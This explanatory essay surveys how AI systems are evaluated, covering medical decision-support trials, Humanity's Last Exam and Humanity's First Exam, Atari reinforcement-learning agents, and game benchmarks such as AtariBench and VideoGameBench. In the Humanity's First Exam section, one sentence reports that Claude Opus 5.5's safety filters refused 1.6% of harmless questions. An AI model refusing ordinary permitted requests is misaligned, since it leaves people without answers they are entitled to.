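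These patients were easier cases than a typical clinic's. The study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints, and required patients to speak English and use a device larger than a phone. The doctors also received AMIE's suggestions before seeing the patient, which could have influenced their own diagnoses and the final ones in the records. That would make AMIE look more accurate. AMIE's 90% is also not fairly comparable with the 34.5% from Oxford, because AMIE got credit if the right diagnosis was anywhere on its list, whereas the Oxford participants had to name the condition themselves.

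### A second opinion for clinicians in Kenya

GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford study, has also been tested with trained users. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most of the clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the clinicians' notes to GPT-4o during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to read a red warning before they can continue.

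*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians read the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Penda and OpenAI ran the study jointly. The error counts are imperfect because the physicians could judge only what was in the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes.

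*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later randomized trial, run between April and July 2025, in which 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which ReachMD reports occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. The difference was again not significant, although the tool did improve documentation and treatment planning.

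The tool may still help patients, because the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Failures were so rare that the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, even before accounting for each clinician treating many patients. Preventing one failure in seven would have lowered the rate only from 2.0% to 1.7%. The trial does rule out a large benefit over two weeks, at least for GPT-4o in clinics where few treatments fail.

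### What a licensing score predicts

A model with a high MedQA score very probably has a lot of textbook knowledge and can apply it to a complete and tidy written case. A low score is a good reason to keep a model away from patients, unless formatting caused it. But once models score above 90%, the test hardly helps to choose between them, and it doesn't measure whether they can get the facts from a patient or make themselves understood.

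To see how much these other skills matter, suppose a user gives a model enough information 60% of the time, the model then finds the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and the user recognizes and accepts it 60% of the time. With these invented numbers, the user ends up with the right diagnosis 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6 ≈ 34% of the time, close to the Oxford result. Perfect medical knowledge would raise this only to 36%, while a model that always asked for the missing facts would raise it to 57%.

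The Oxford study tested the same models on the same scenarios with and without users, so it could separate a lack of knowledge from a failure to apply it with a person. Nearly all of the shortfall in naming the condition came from the exchange with the user. But the models alone chose the wrong action about 44% of the time, and adding a person raised that error rate by only 12 points. So despite their high exam scores, the models of 2024 often made mistakes on their own in the decision that matters most to a patient's safety.

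Some of the failures in the exchange were also due to the model. Good doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms are important. A model that answers before it has the facts lacks the doctor's skill of asking for them, which is more like exploring an unfamiliar game than answering exam questions.

The UK's medical licensing assessment has a written test of knowledge and a separate practical test in which candidates respond to situations from medical practice. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) proposes evaluating medical AI in a similar way. Evaluators would first identify the separate abilities that safe practice requires, either by asking experts or by looking for patterns in models' scores across many tasks. They would then choose a suitable test for each ability, such as a conversation with an actor playing someone who has just received tragic news as a test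 of empathy. The paper also recommends item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test taker.

If this works, evaluators could predict which cases a model will handle well and send the borderline ones to a doctor. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which three factors explained 82% of the variation in language models' scores on 27 tasks, so the approach is at least feasible. But they warn that abilities psychologists have identified in people may not exist in the same form in AI.

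Better tests will be of limited use if their results always come late. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analyzed 11,628 publications and found that the median randomized trial tested a model that was 21 months old. Of the trials that named a model, 62% used one from a discontinued family. Trials that used a current family tested models no older than those in other kinds of study, so the delay comes mostly from the choice of model and not from the time a trial takes. Newer models have clearly improved at exam questions, and probably at reading real records and interviewing patients. It is much less certain how much they have improved at helping an untrained person with a bad headache, because the Oxford results come from models that were current in late 2024.

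## Exams written for AI: Humanity's Last Exam and Humanity's First Exam

Once the best models all score above 90% on an exam, test makers can write a harder one or look for easy questions that models still get wrong. A harder exam measures a model's ceiling, the most difficult work it can do at least some of the time, while an exam of easy questions can measure its floor, the simple work it can do every time. Humanity's Last Exam, from 2025, is the best-known test of the ceiling. Humanity's First Exam, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tests the floor.

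### Questions that models had already failed

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 2,500 very hard questions. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. Each question had to have a short answer that software could check. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another is which syllables in a Hebrew verse from the Psalms end in a consonant, according to recent research on an old pronunciation tradition.

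Before any reviewer saw a question, the submission system gave it to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if all of them got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could also go forward if only one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped choose the final 2,500.

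Early in 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. These scores are low partly because a filter removed questions that the models could answer, and most attempts to write a question failed for this reason. Suppose a chemist writes 100 questions and GPT-4o answers 80 of them. The filter removes those 80, and GPT-4o's score on the other 20 will be close to zero. So a low score shows that experts can find questions the model fails, but it doesn't show how often the model fails an expert's questions. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design" and attribute the few correct answers to models varying from one try to the next.

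The filter also favors models that were not used in it. On the text questions, o3-mini scored 13.4% and o1 scored 7.8%. Some of that lead is probably real, but o3-mini also had an advantage because the questions had not been screened against it.

### Disputed answers

A question with a wrong official answer has a good chance of passing such a filter, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong official answer, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 of those 950 and all 50 faulty questions, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%.

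Reviewers were unlikely to catch all of these, since they did not have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked 321 chemistry and biology questions with the help of an agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The rest depended on interpretation.

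Phan and colleagues ran their own audits, in which the question writers could reply to objections. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The estimate for those three subjects rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed.

A team at Alibaba, which also develops language models, was much stricter. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted only 668 of the 2,500 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. The team also counted faults such as ambiguous wording and set aside questions it could not settle, so these figures don't show that three-quarters of the official answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or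 answer had been wrong.

### From 3% to 68%

Phan and colleagues expected scores to rise quickly and thought models might pass 50% by the end of 2025. On May 1, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.3% on Scale AI's leaderboard, according to Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*. On a later version of the leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the top score is 54.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 46.1%.

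These scores may be closer to the maximum than they look. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect test taker would score about 85%, a limit Scale Labs calls the "noise ceiling". To prepare for it, the organizers maintain a second version of the exam, correcting errors and replacing easy questions with harder ones. They released an update in September 2026.

In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam in its index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same organizers. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, specifies one try per question and no tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. The rise from 54.8% on the original exam to 68% on HLE-Diamond doesn't measure progress, because the questions changed.

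Half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and half tests knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but only 58% and 50% on knowledge. The best models now lose most of their points on facts that very few people know, such as details of a hummingbird's tendons. If intelligence is the ability to learn, as Chollet holds, not knowing such facts is almost no evidence about a model's intelligence.

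Phan and colleagues write that a very high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not by itself suggest AGI. Experts made the same point in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* when Gemini 3 reached 48.4%.

### Easy questions and a strict scoring rule

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. The paper gives two examples with pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and the other asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

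The questions come in 136 families of four. Questions in a family share the same task but differ in details such as names, layout or colors. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that models got wrong, though less strictly. They kept a question if at least one of five models (seven for the variants) failed it at least once in four tries. They then asked four people to answer one question from each family and dropped the family if fewer than three succeeded.

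Every model answered each question six times, without tools. A model's single-try score is simply the share of answers that were right. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be right. If c of the six are right, this chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With five right answers out of six it is 5/15, so one slip costs the model two-thirds of the credit for that question. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance that 16 answers, four to each question, are all right.

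This table gives results from November 2026, with each model at its highest tested reasoning setting:

| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all right | Four tries at each of four questions, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
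| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models average 85.8% in the last column. Claude Opus 5.5 scored low partly because its safety filters blocked 1.6% of its answers to these harmless questions. Without the refusals, it would have scored 67.4%.

### How 95% becomes 80% or 44%

If an exam has 100 questions in 25 families of four, a model that always gets the same 95 right and the other 5 wrong averages 95%. If those five questions belong to five different families, the model gets everything right in only 20 of the 25 families, or 80%. If four of the five belong to the same family, it fails only two families and scores 92%.

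Another model also averages 95%, but its mistakes are random, so it has a 95% chance of answering any question correctly on each attempt. Its chance of giving 16 right answers in a row is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. All three cases have the same average, so the average doesn't distinguish them.

Gemini 4 Carbon, with 95.6% and 80.5%, resembles the model with five bad questions in five families. Among the 12 best models, most families with any mistakes had them on only one question. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, and models rarely failed the other three.

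Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail easy tasks for lack of ability. However, their measure of ability is generous, because a model passes if it gets at least one of 16 answers in a family right, even if it can never solve three of the family's four questions. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that this model, at least, fails mostly because it can't solve certain questions, and very little because it is inconsistent. It got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so asking it again almost never changed the outcome. Its remaining failures are on about a dozen questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time.

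The study also didn't test people on whole families of questions, so it doesn't show that 92.4% is below human level. The human testers got 90.8% of their answers right on one try, which is lower than the single-try scores of the 12 best models. Kelly and colleagues attribute all the errors to slips by the testers, who worked without calculators or copy and paste. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each question right would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, even without repeats.

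### Errors in seeing

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These shares are approximate because the errors were classified by Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, but when Gemini 4 Carbon classified them again, it attributed a similar share, 72%, to visual perception. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, so a question with a picture produced roughly twice as many wrong answers as one with only text.

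People and models showed almost opposite strengths, although the comparison uses slightly different sets of questions. People did best on vision tasks, such as counting mugs, with 84%, and worst on mathematics and following procedures, such as reversing a string of letters, with 76%. Models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and procedures.

Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its all-correct rate fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3.1 points on vision. More reasoning may not help a model that has misread the picture at the start.

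Some errors look more like memorized answers applied to the wrong question. In 8% of wrong answers, the model gave the textbook solution to a familiar puzzle even though its key detail had changed, or accepted a false premise. The medical models that did worse when "None of the other answers" replaced the right option may have had a similar problem.

### What a better exam can and cannot catch

Humanity's First Exam shows that better exams can fix part of the problem. A pass on the bar exam doesn't show that a model will miscount mugs, and an average score from a single try doesn't show whether its mistakes are random or always the same. Exams can also detect overconfidence. In Humanity's Last Exam, models state how confident they are in each answer. In early 2025, the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 73 to 89 points. On Scale's later leaderboard, it is 39 points for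 the top model and 20 for the second.

Developers can work on such weaknesses once they know about them. GPT-5.5, one of the models Kelly and colleagues used to select questions, has an all-correct rate of 51.7%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Part of this gap may again come from the filter, which selected for mistakes by GPT-5.5 but not by its successors. Even so, the exam has little room left to measure further progress by the best model.

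Neither exam tests exploration, because each question supplies all the information needed and ends with the model's first reply. Kelly and colleagues chose single replies so that scores would reflect the model and not its harness. Adding harder questions or more variants would not test exploration either.

Humanity's First Exam also cannot test long sequences of actions, even though consistency seems closely related to them. A model that takes the right step 99% of the time will get through 300 steps without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But one wrong step rarely ends a game. A model that detects a dead end can turn back and may still finish, while one that doesn't may try the same door for hours. Two models with the same score on Humanity's First Exam could differ greatly in their ability to detect and recover from mistakes.

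Kelly and colleagues hope to extend their method to tasks with many steps. A test maker could go further by hiding the rules, letting each answer change the next question, and counting how many tries the model needs. Such a test could measure how well a model explores and carries out long sequences of actions, but it would effectively be a game.

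## Atari games from 2013 to 2026

AI researchers used video games to test whether one method could learn many different tasks. Their standard test games came from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues presented free software that lets a program play these games on an ordinary computer. The program receives the screen image and the score, then chooses one of 18 joystick actions. This interface is the same for every game, so researchers can try one method on dozens of them.

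Bellemare and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing Atari. The games vary a lot, from shooters to sports to mazes. They are interesting enough to resemble problems a program might face elsewhere. And companies made them for people to enjoy, so AI researchers could not design them to suit their own methods.

As a safeguard, the paper also proposed that researchers adjust a method on a few games, then test it once on games they had not used, and make no further changes. Bellemare and colleagues adjusted their own methods on five games and tested them on 50 others. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five and much worse on the rest. But even on the test games, each program practiced for 5,000 rounds before its score counted. A good result therefore meant that one learning method worked for many games, not that a program that had mastered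 one game could play the next.

On 15 of the 55 games, none of the 2012 methods beat simple baselines such as pressing random buttons. In Tennis, the best strategy was to do nothing, because a player who never serves can't lose a point.

### From DQN to Agent57

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses an action, observes the result and receives a reward, which in Atari games is usually the change in score. Over many rounds, it adjusts its choices to collect as much reward as it can.

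Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined this idea with a neural network. Their agent, the deep Q-network or DQN, takes in the last four screens and gives each possible action a value Q, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. Correct values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current situation, a is the action, r is the immediate reward, and s′ is the next situation, where the agent will choose the action a′ with the highest value. E is the average over the possible outcomes. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less.

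In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose moving left earns no points now but leads to a situation whose best action has a value of 10. With γ = 0.99, moving left should have a value of 9.9. If the network's estimate is 4, training pushes it up towards 9.9. Repeating this many times passes credit for a broken brick back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

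DQN stored its most recent million frames and trained on random samples from them, because consecutive frames are too similar to teach it much. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of seven games, using the same design and settings. DQN beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three.

Later agents did much better on most games. By 2019, DeepMind's R2D2 had beaten the usual human baseline on 52 of 57 games and MuZero on 51, but they learned almost nothing on some of the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of correct actions before it earns its first point, so random attempts give it nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the reward comes only at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for every missed gate, so the agent can't easily tell which moves were bad.

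Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, dealt with the lack of early points by adding a second reward for novelty:

r = r(game) + β r(novelty)

The novelty reward is high when the agent reaches a situation it has not met in the current round and has rarely met in training. The weight β controls how much the agent explores. For games like Skiing, the agent needs a discount factor γ very close to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 moves away keeps 0.004% of its value, but with γ = 0.9999 it keeps 90%. Such a high γ for every game made learning unstable. Agent57 therefore learns 32 strategies with different values of β and γ, and a controller favors the ones that have recently earned the most points. It became the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games.

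### What "above human" means

Raw scores from different games are not comparable, since a good score is 20 in Pong and several hundred thousand in some shooters. Researchers therefore use a human-normalized score, which Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* defines as

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

On the human-normalized scale, random play gets 0 and the human player gets 100. In DeepMind's tests of DQN, the human was a professional games tester. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 points, the human baseline is 30.5, and Agent57 scored 790.4. Agent57's human-normalized score is therefore 100 × (790.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 2,739.

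A very high human-normalized score can also come from a weak human baseline. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, random play scores −18.6 and the human scored only −16.4. Agent57 scored 23.9, which gives a normalized score of 1,933, mostly because the human barely beat random play. In Skiing, where the human baseline is strong, Agent57's normalized score was 101. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may underestimate how well people can play.

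Averages over many games are even easier to misread. MuZero scored 27,469 in Beam Rider. An agent with that score and zero in the other 56 games would average 482, almost five times the human level of 100, even though it could play only one game. MuZero's mean over the 57 games was 5,662, higher than Agent57's 4,766, but it did no better than random play in Venture.

Badia and colleagues therefore also limit each game's score to between 0 and 100 before averaging. With this cap, Agent57 gets 100 and MuZero 89.9. The capped mean better shows whether an agent can handle every game, but it doesn't measure improvement beyond the human baseline.

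### Forty-one years of skiing

Agent57 needed up to 5 billion frames of practice per game to pass the human baseline on the first 51 games. Skiing, the last one, took 78 billion. The Atari 2600 shows 60 frames per second, so these numbers are easy to convert into playing time:

| Agent | Frames of practice on one game | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013) | 10 million | about 46 hours |
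| MEME (2022) | 200 million | 39 days |
| Agent57 (2020), first 51 games | up to 5 billion | up to 2.6 years |
| Agent57 (2020), Skiing | 78 billion | 41 years |

A person who played the Atari game Skiing for eight hours every day would need more than 120 years to get as much practice at it as Agent57 had. Agent57 could practice this much only because 256 copies of it played at once, much faster than normal speed.

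Comparing people and programs by hours of practice is not entirely fair because, as Bellemare and colleagues note, people bring knowledge that is hard to build into a program. An adult who sees a skier and two flags will probably guess the aim of the game, while Agent57 had to learn even which object on the screen it controlled. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes such initial knowledge into account. But it seems unlikely that this knowledge alone explains a difference of four decades of practice.

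Later agents needed less practice. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored about 41,000 in Alien after 200 million frames, which is still 39 days of play. That score is far above the human baseline of 7,128. Agent57 scored only about 3,100 after a billion frames.

Developers can, as Chollet puts it, "buy" skill with training data, so a high score can reflect all this practice rather than general ability. He compares the efforts to master video games with the history of computer chess. In the 1970s, many researchers thought that a program would need planning, learning and other general abilities to play chess well, because people do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but what its builders had learned was of little use outside similar board games.

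Agents for more complex games had the same problem. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a real-time battle game between two teams of five. According to Chollet, it trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions learned to beat it reliably within days. Chollet extends his criticism to DeepMind's work on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which its agent AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in 2019.

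By 2020, Atari researchers had also largely lost the safeguard that Bellemare and colleagues proposed. All 57 games were well known, and Badia and colleagues compared versions of Agent57 on ten of the games that also counted towards its final result, so the scores could not show how well the method would work on games nobody had prepared for.

An agent that needs a lot of practice could still learn something general and end up with a good understanding of the game. Changing the game after the agent has mastered it is a more direct test of whether it has.

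### When the game gets easier

A lower score after a change to a game proves little if the change made the game harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) mostly made games easier or changed only their appearance. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts. In one of their versions of Pong, the opponent freezes after returning the ball.

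In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so its position shows roughly where the ball is. Earlier research had found that agents learn to watch the opponent's paddle and use it to return the ball. This strategy fails when the opponent stops moving, as it does in the new version. A person who watches the ball would find the new version no harder.

Blüml and colleagues tested several types of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games. They took most of the agents from public repositories and trained a few themselves. Each agent had practiced on the original game for 200 million frames under a standard protocol. To prevent agents from simply memorizing a sequence of button presses, the software repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of following its new choice. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, a 2017 review of how researchers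 use the Atari games, had recommended such common rules for testing.

Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. The size of the drop depended more on the agent's design than on its learning algorithm. Agents that worked with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost the least, about 20%. IMPALA, which had a more complex network than the other pixel-based agents, still scored above expert humans on average, so the paper's title does not apply to every agent tested.

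To check that the variations were not harder for people, the team recruited 128 people online and assigned each one a game. Participants practiced for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for 15 minutes and then played a variation for 15 minutes. They adapted far better than the agents. They had the advantage of being able to keep learning while they played the variation, whereas the agents had finished training, but crossing a road with stationary cars should not require extra practice.

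### General models at the same controls

Language models that accept images have broad knowledge but usually no special training for the game they play, whereas agents like DQN learn one game from scratch. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, November 2026) tested such language models on 20 Atari games, with ten 30-second runs per game.

Their harness explains the rules and controls in text. It then shows the model the current screen, three recent clips of its play, and up to three earlier clips in which it scored or lost a life. The model writes a short thought and chooses between one and ten actions, each of which lasts a tenth of a second. The game pauses while the model thinks. (Fu and colleagues count 30 frames per second, so at the console's original speed each run would last only 15 seconds.)

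Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks among the general models, and random play was near the bottom. For 16 of the games, Fu and colleagues could also test publicly available agents that other researchers had trained on that game alone. These specialists came first in 14 of the 16, with an average rank of 1.19.

The study doesn't report human scores, and the old human baselines come from longer games, so it can't show whether the models play better or worse than people. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.5 points in 30 seconds of Breakout, which can't be compared with the human baseline of 30.5.

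The specialists' lead shows that an Atari ranking is a poor measure of generality. A Breakout agent can play only Breakout, and the results of Blüml and colleagues suggest that even a small change to the game might disrupt its play. GPT-5.4 plays all 20 games after reading a page of instructions, and it can also write a legal memo or discuss a diagnosis. It is by far the more general system by any definition based on breadth, yet it usually loses to the specialists. Atari scores are therefore weak evidence for or against general intelligence, and this was already true of the high scores Agent57 achieved.

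AtariBench also gives little evidence of how efficiently a model learns. The model gets the rules in advance, plays for half a minute, and starts the next run with no memory of the last. A person would probably play Breakout better on the tenth try than on the first.

### Where the models go wrong

To find out why the models struggle, Fu and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about scenes from ten of the games. Perception questions ask what is on the screen, such as the number of yellow fish. Motion questions show several frames and ask which way something is moving. Decision questions ask for the best next move. This table gives the share of correct answers for some of the models:

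| Model and reasoning effort | Perception | Motion | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 88% | 51% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4, low | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 91% | 73% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Most models could see what was on the screen but had trouble telling how it was moving. In one run of Breakout, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the ball was moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left. It then moved the paddle right five times. More reasoning didn't help, much as Kelly and colleagues found for the picture questions in Humanity's First Exam. Small differences in the table mean little because each column is based on only 20 questions, which every model answered five times.

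Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol, which did not play the games, to review 300 moments from the play of three other models. It found clear mistakes in 106 of them. The most common were errors about motion (41), followed by poor decisions or badly executed plans (27). Only four mistakes involved exploration or a misunderstanding of the rules, though there would probably have been more if the harness had not explained each game first.

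The harness caused some mistakes too. In Freeway, GPT-5.4 described a car as to the right of the chicken when it had already passed to the left. The description matched an older frame in the same prompt. Fu and colleagues took 28 cases with similar errors and prompted the models again. The models still misjudged positions in 11 cases when given the full history, but in only 3 when given just the current frame. Longer histories could be worse. When the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash contained the entire history of a Breakout game, the model did nothing in 49% of its later turns, compared with 0.7% under the standard harness.

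The strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, did not play. They may well do better, since GPT-5.6-Sol answered 93% of the motion questions correctly, compared with 74% for the best model that played. But a multiple-choice question needs only one answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had to make almost five decisions per second of game time, which was possible only because the game paused for each one.

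## Games in real time: VideoGameBench and Portal

AtariBench paused the game whenever a model had to think. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025), built at Princeton University, gave models no such pauses, just as ordinary players get none. It tested whether five models could finish whole commercial games from the 1990s, most of which keep running while the player thinks. No model completed even 5% of a game.

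### Ten games and very little help

The ten games come from the Game Boy, Nintendo's handheld console, and from MS-DOS, the operating system of early PCs. Seven are public: the shooter Doom II, the racing game The Need for Speed, Kirby's Dream Land, The Legend of Zelda: Link's Awakening, Pokémon Crystal, the strategy game Civilization, and the puzzle game The Incredible Machine. Zhang and colleagues keep the other three secret and run them on a private server. Developers can practice on 13 other games.

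The model receives the raw screen image and a short text about the game's goals and controls. The harness also sends the last few frames and the model's earlier reasoning, and it lets the model keep written notes. The rules forbid labels drawn over the picture, data from the game's memory and hints about how to play, but some of the game descriptions come close to hints. The text for The Need for Speed explains that the car won't move until the player shifts up a gear, and the text for Civilization recommends exploring early.

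Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that guides and videos exist online for almost every video game, so even the secret games may be contaminated. *OmniGameArena*, another real-time test, reduces this problem by using twelve newly built games.

To give credit for partial progress, the team collected YouTube walkthroughs whose descriptions list the time at which each level begins. They saved the picture at each of these checkpoints as a perceptual hash, a short code that barely changes when an image changes slightly. While a model plays, software compares every frame with the saved codes, and a close match means that the model has reached that checkpoint. The score for a game is then

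score = time of the furthest checkpoint in the walkthrough / length of the walkthrough

If a model reaches a checkpoint 15 minutes into a 60-minute walkthrough, it scores 25%, however long it took to get there. Progress between checkpoints doesn't count. The official time limit is 20 times the walkthrough's length, but to save money the team ended runs that had stopped making progress, and each model played each game only once.

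### Why a good decision comes too late

The Game Boy shows about 60 frames per second. Suppose the harness captures a screen at frame 0, when an enemy is 90 pixels from Kirby and approaching at one pixel per frame. The model recognizes the enemy and sends a command to jump over it, but this takes three seconds, so the command arrives at frame 180. The enemy has already hit Kirby at frame 90. A person with a reaction time of a quarter of a second would have responded by frame 15.

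In principle, a model could allow for the delay by predicting where the enemy will be when the command arrives, but it would have to know in advance how long it was going to think. Giving the model more of the game's history can help it remember where it has been, but the extra images take time to process, so its actions arrive even later.

VideoGameBench Lite removes the delay by pausing the game while the model chooses its next command. In the Game Boy games, each command then runs for about half a second, or 30 frames, before the game pauses again. In the example, the model could wait for two turns, see the enemy 30 pixels away at frame 60, and jump in time. It still couldn't react to anything that happened while a command was running.

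### What pausing changed in 2025

This table shows the scores on the full test, on the three test games in the Lite version, and on three simple practice games that the team wrote to check basic skills:

| Model | Full test, no pausing | Lite, paused | Clicking on targets | Dragging along a path | Walking through mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48% | 1.6% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
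| GPT-4o | 0.09% | 1.6% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0% | 1.6% | 100% | 10% | 80% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

Pausing the games made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's progress, which was 4.8% of Kirby's Dream Land with or without it. The score with pausing was three times as high only because that 4.8% was averaged over three games instead of ten. Judging by Kirby's time limit, a walkthrough takes about 19 minutes, so 4.8% is less than a minute of progress.

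The pauses did help GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which went from 0% to 4.8% in Kirby. Zhang and colleagues also report that every model played considerably better in the Lite version, even in Doom II, where none of them scored. But delay can't have been the main obstacle, because no model reached the first checkpoint in Doom II or Zelda even with the game paused. In the full test, the models also did poorly in three games that don't require quick reactions. GPT-4o scored 0.9% in Pokémon Crystal, and every other score in that game, Civilization and The Incredible Machine was zero.

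Some models lacked the basic control that the games require. Players of The Incredible Machine have to drag parts into place, but in the practice game for dragging, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed any of the ten drags. The practice games had a limit of 250 actions but no time limit. One of the paper's authors completed all three through the same interface, so the images and commands were good enough for a person.

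Like scores on a saturated exam, scores this low hardly separate the models. The secret games also add little information, because all five models scored zero on them and on most of the public games.

### Knowing what to do and failing to do it

In the first room of Zelda, every model correctly located the exit at the bottom of the screen. The models then pressed "down" repeatedly, regardless of where the character was standing. Zhang and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", a term from earlier research on games. An exam question about the location of the door would not have revealed the problem, because the models would have answered it correctly.

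Other failures began when a model misread the screen. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up all its ammunition on an enemy that was already dead. In Zelda, GPT-4o wrongly inferred that it had spoken to a character because an earlier frame showed the player standing beside that character.

When GPT-4o entered a new area in Doom II, it also overwrote its notes on the places it had already visited, and then walked back and forth between the same areas.

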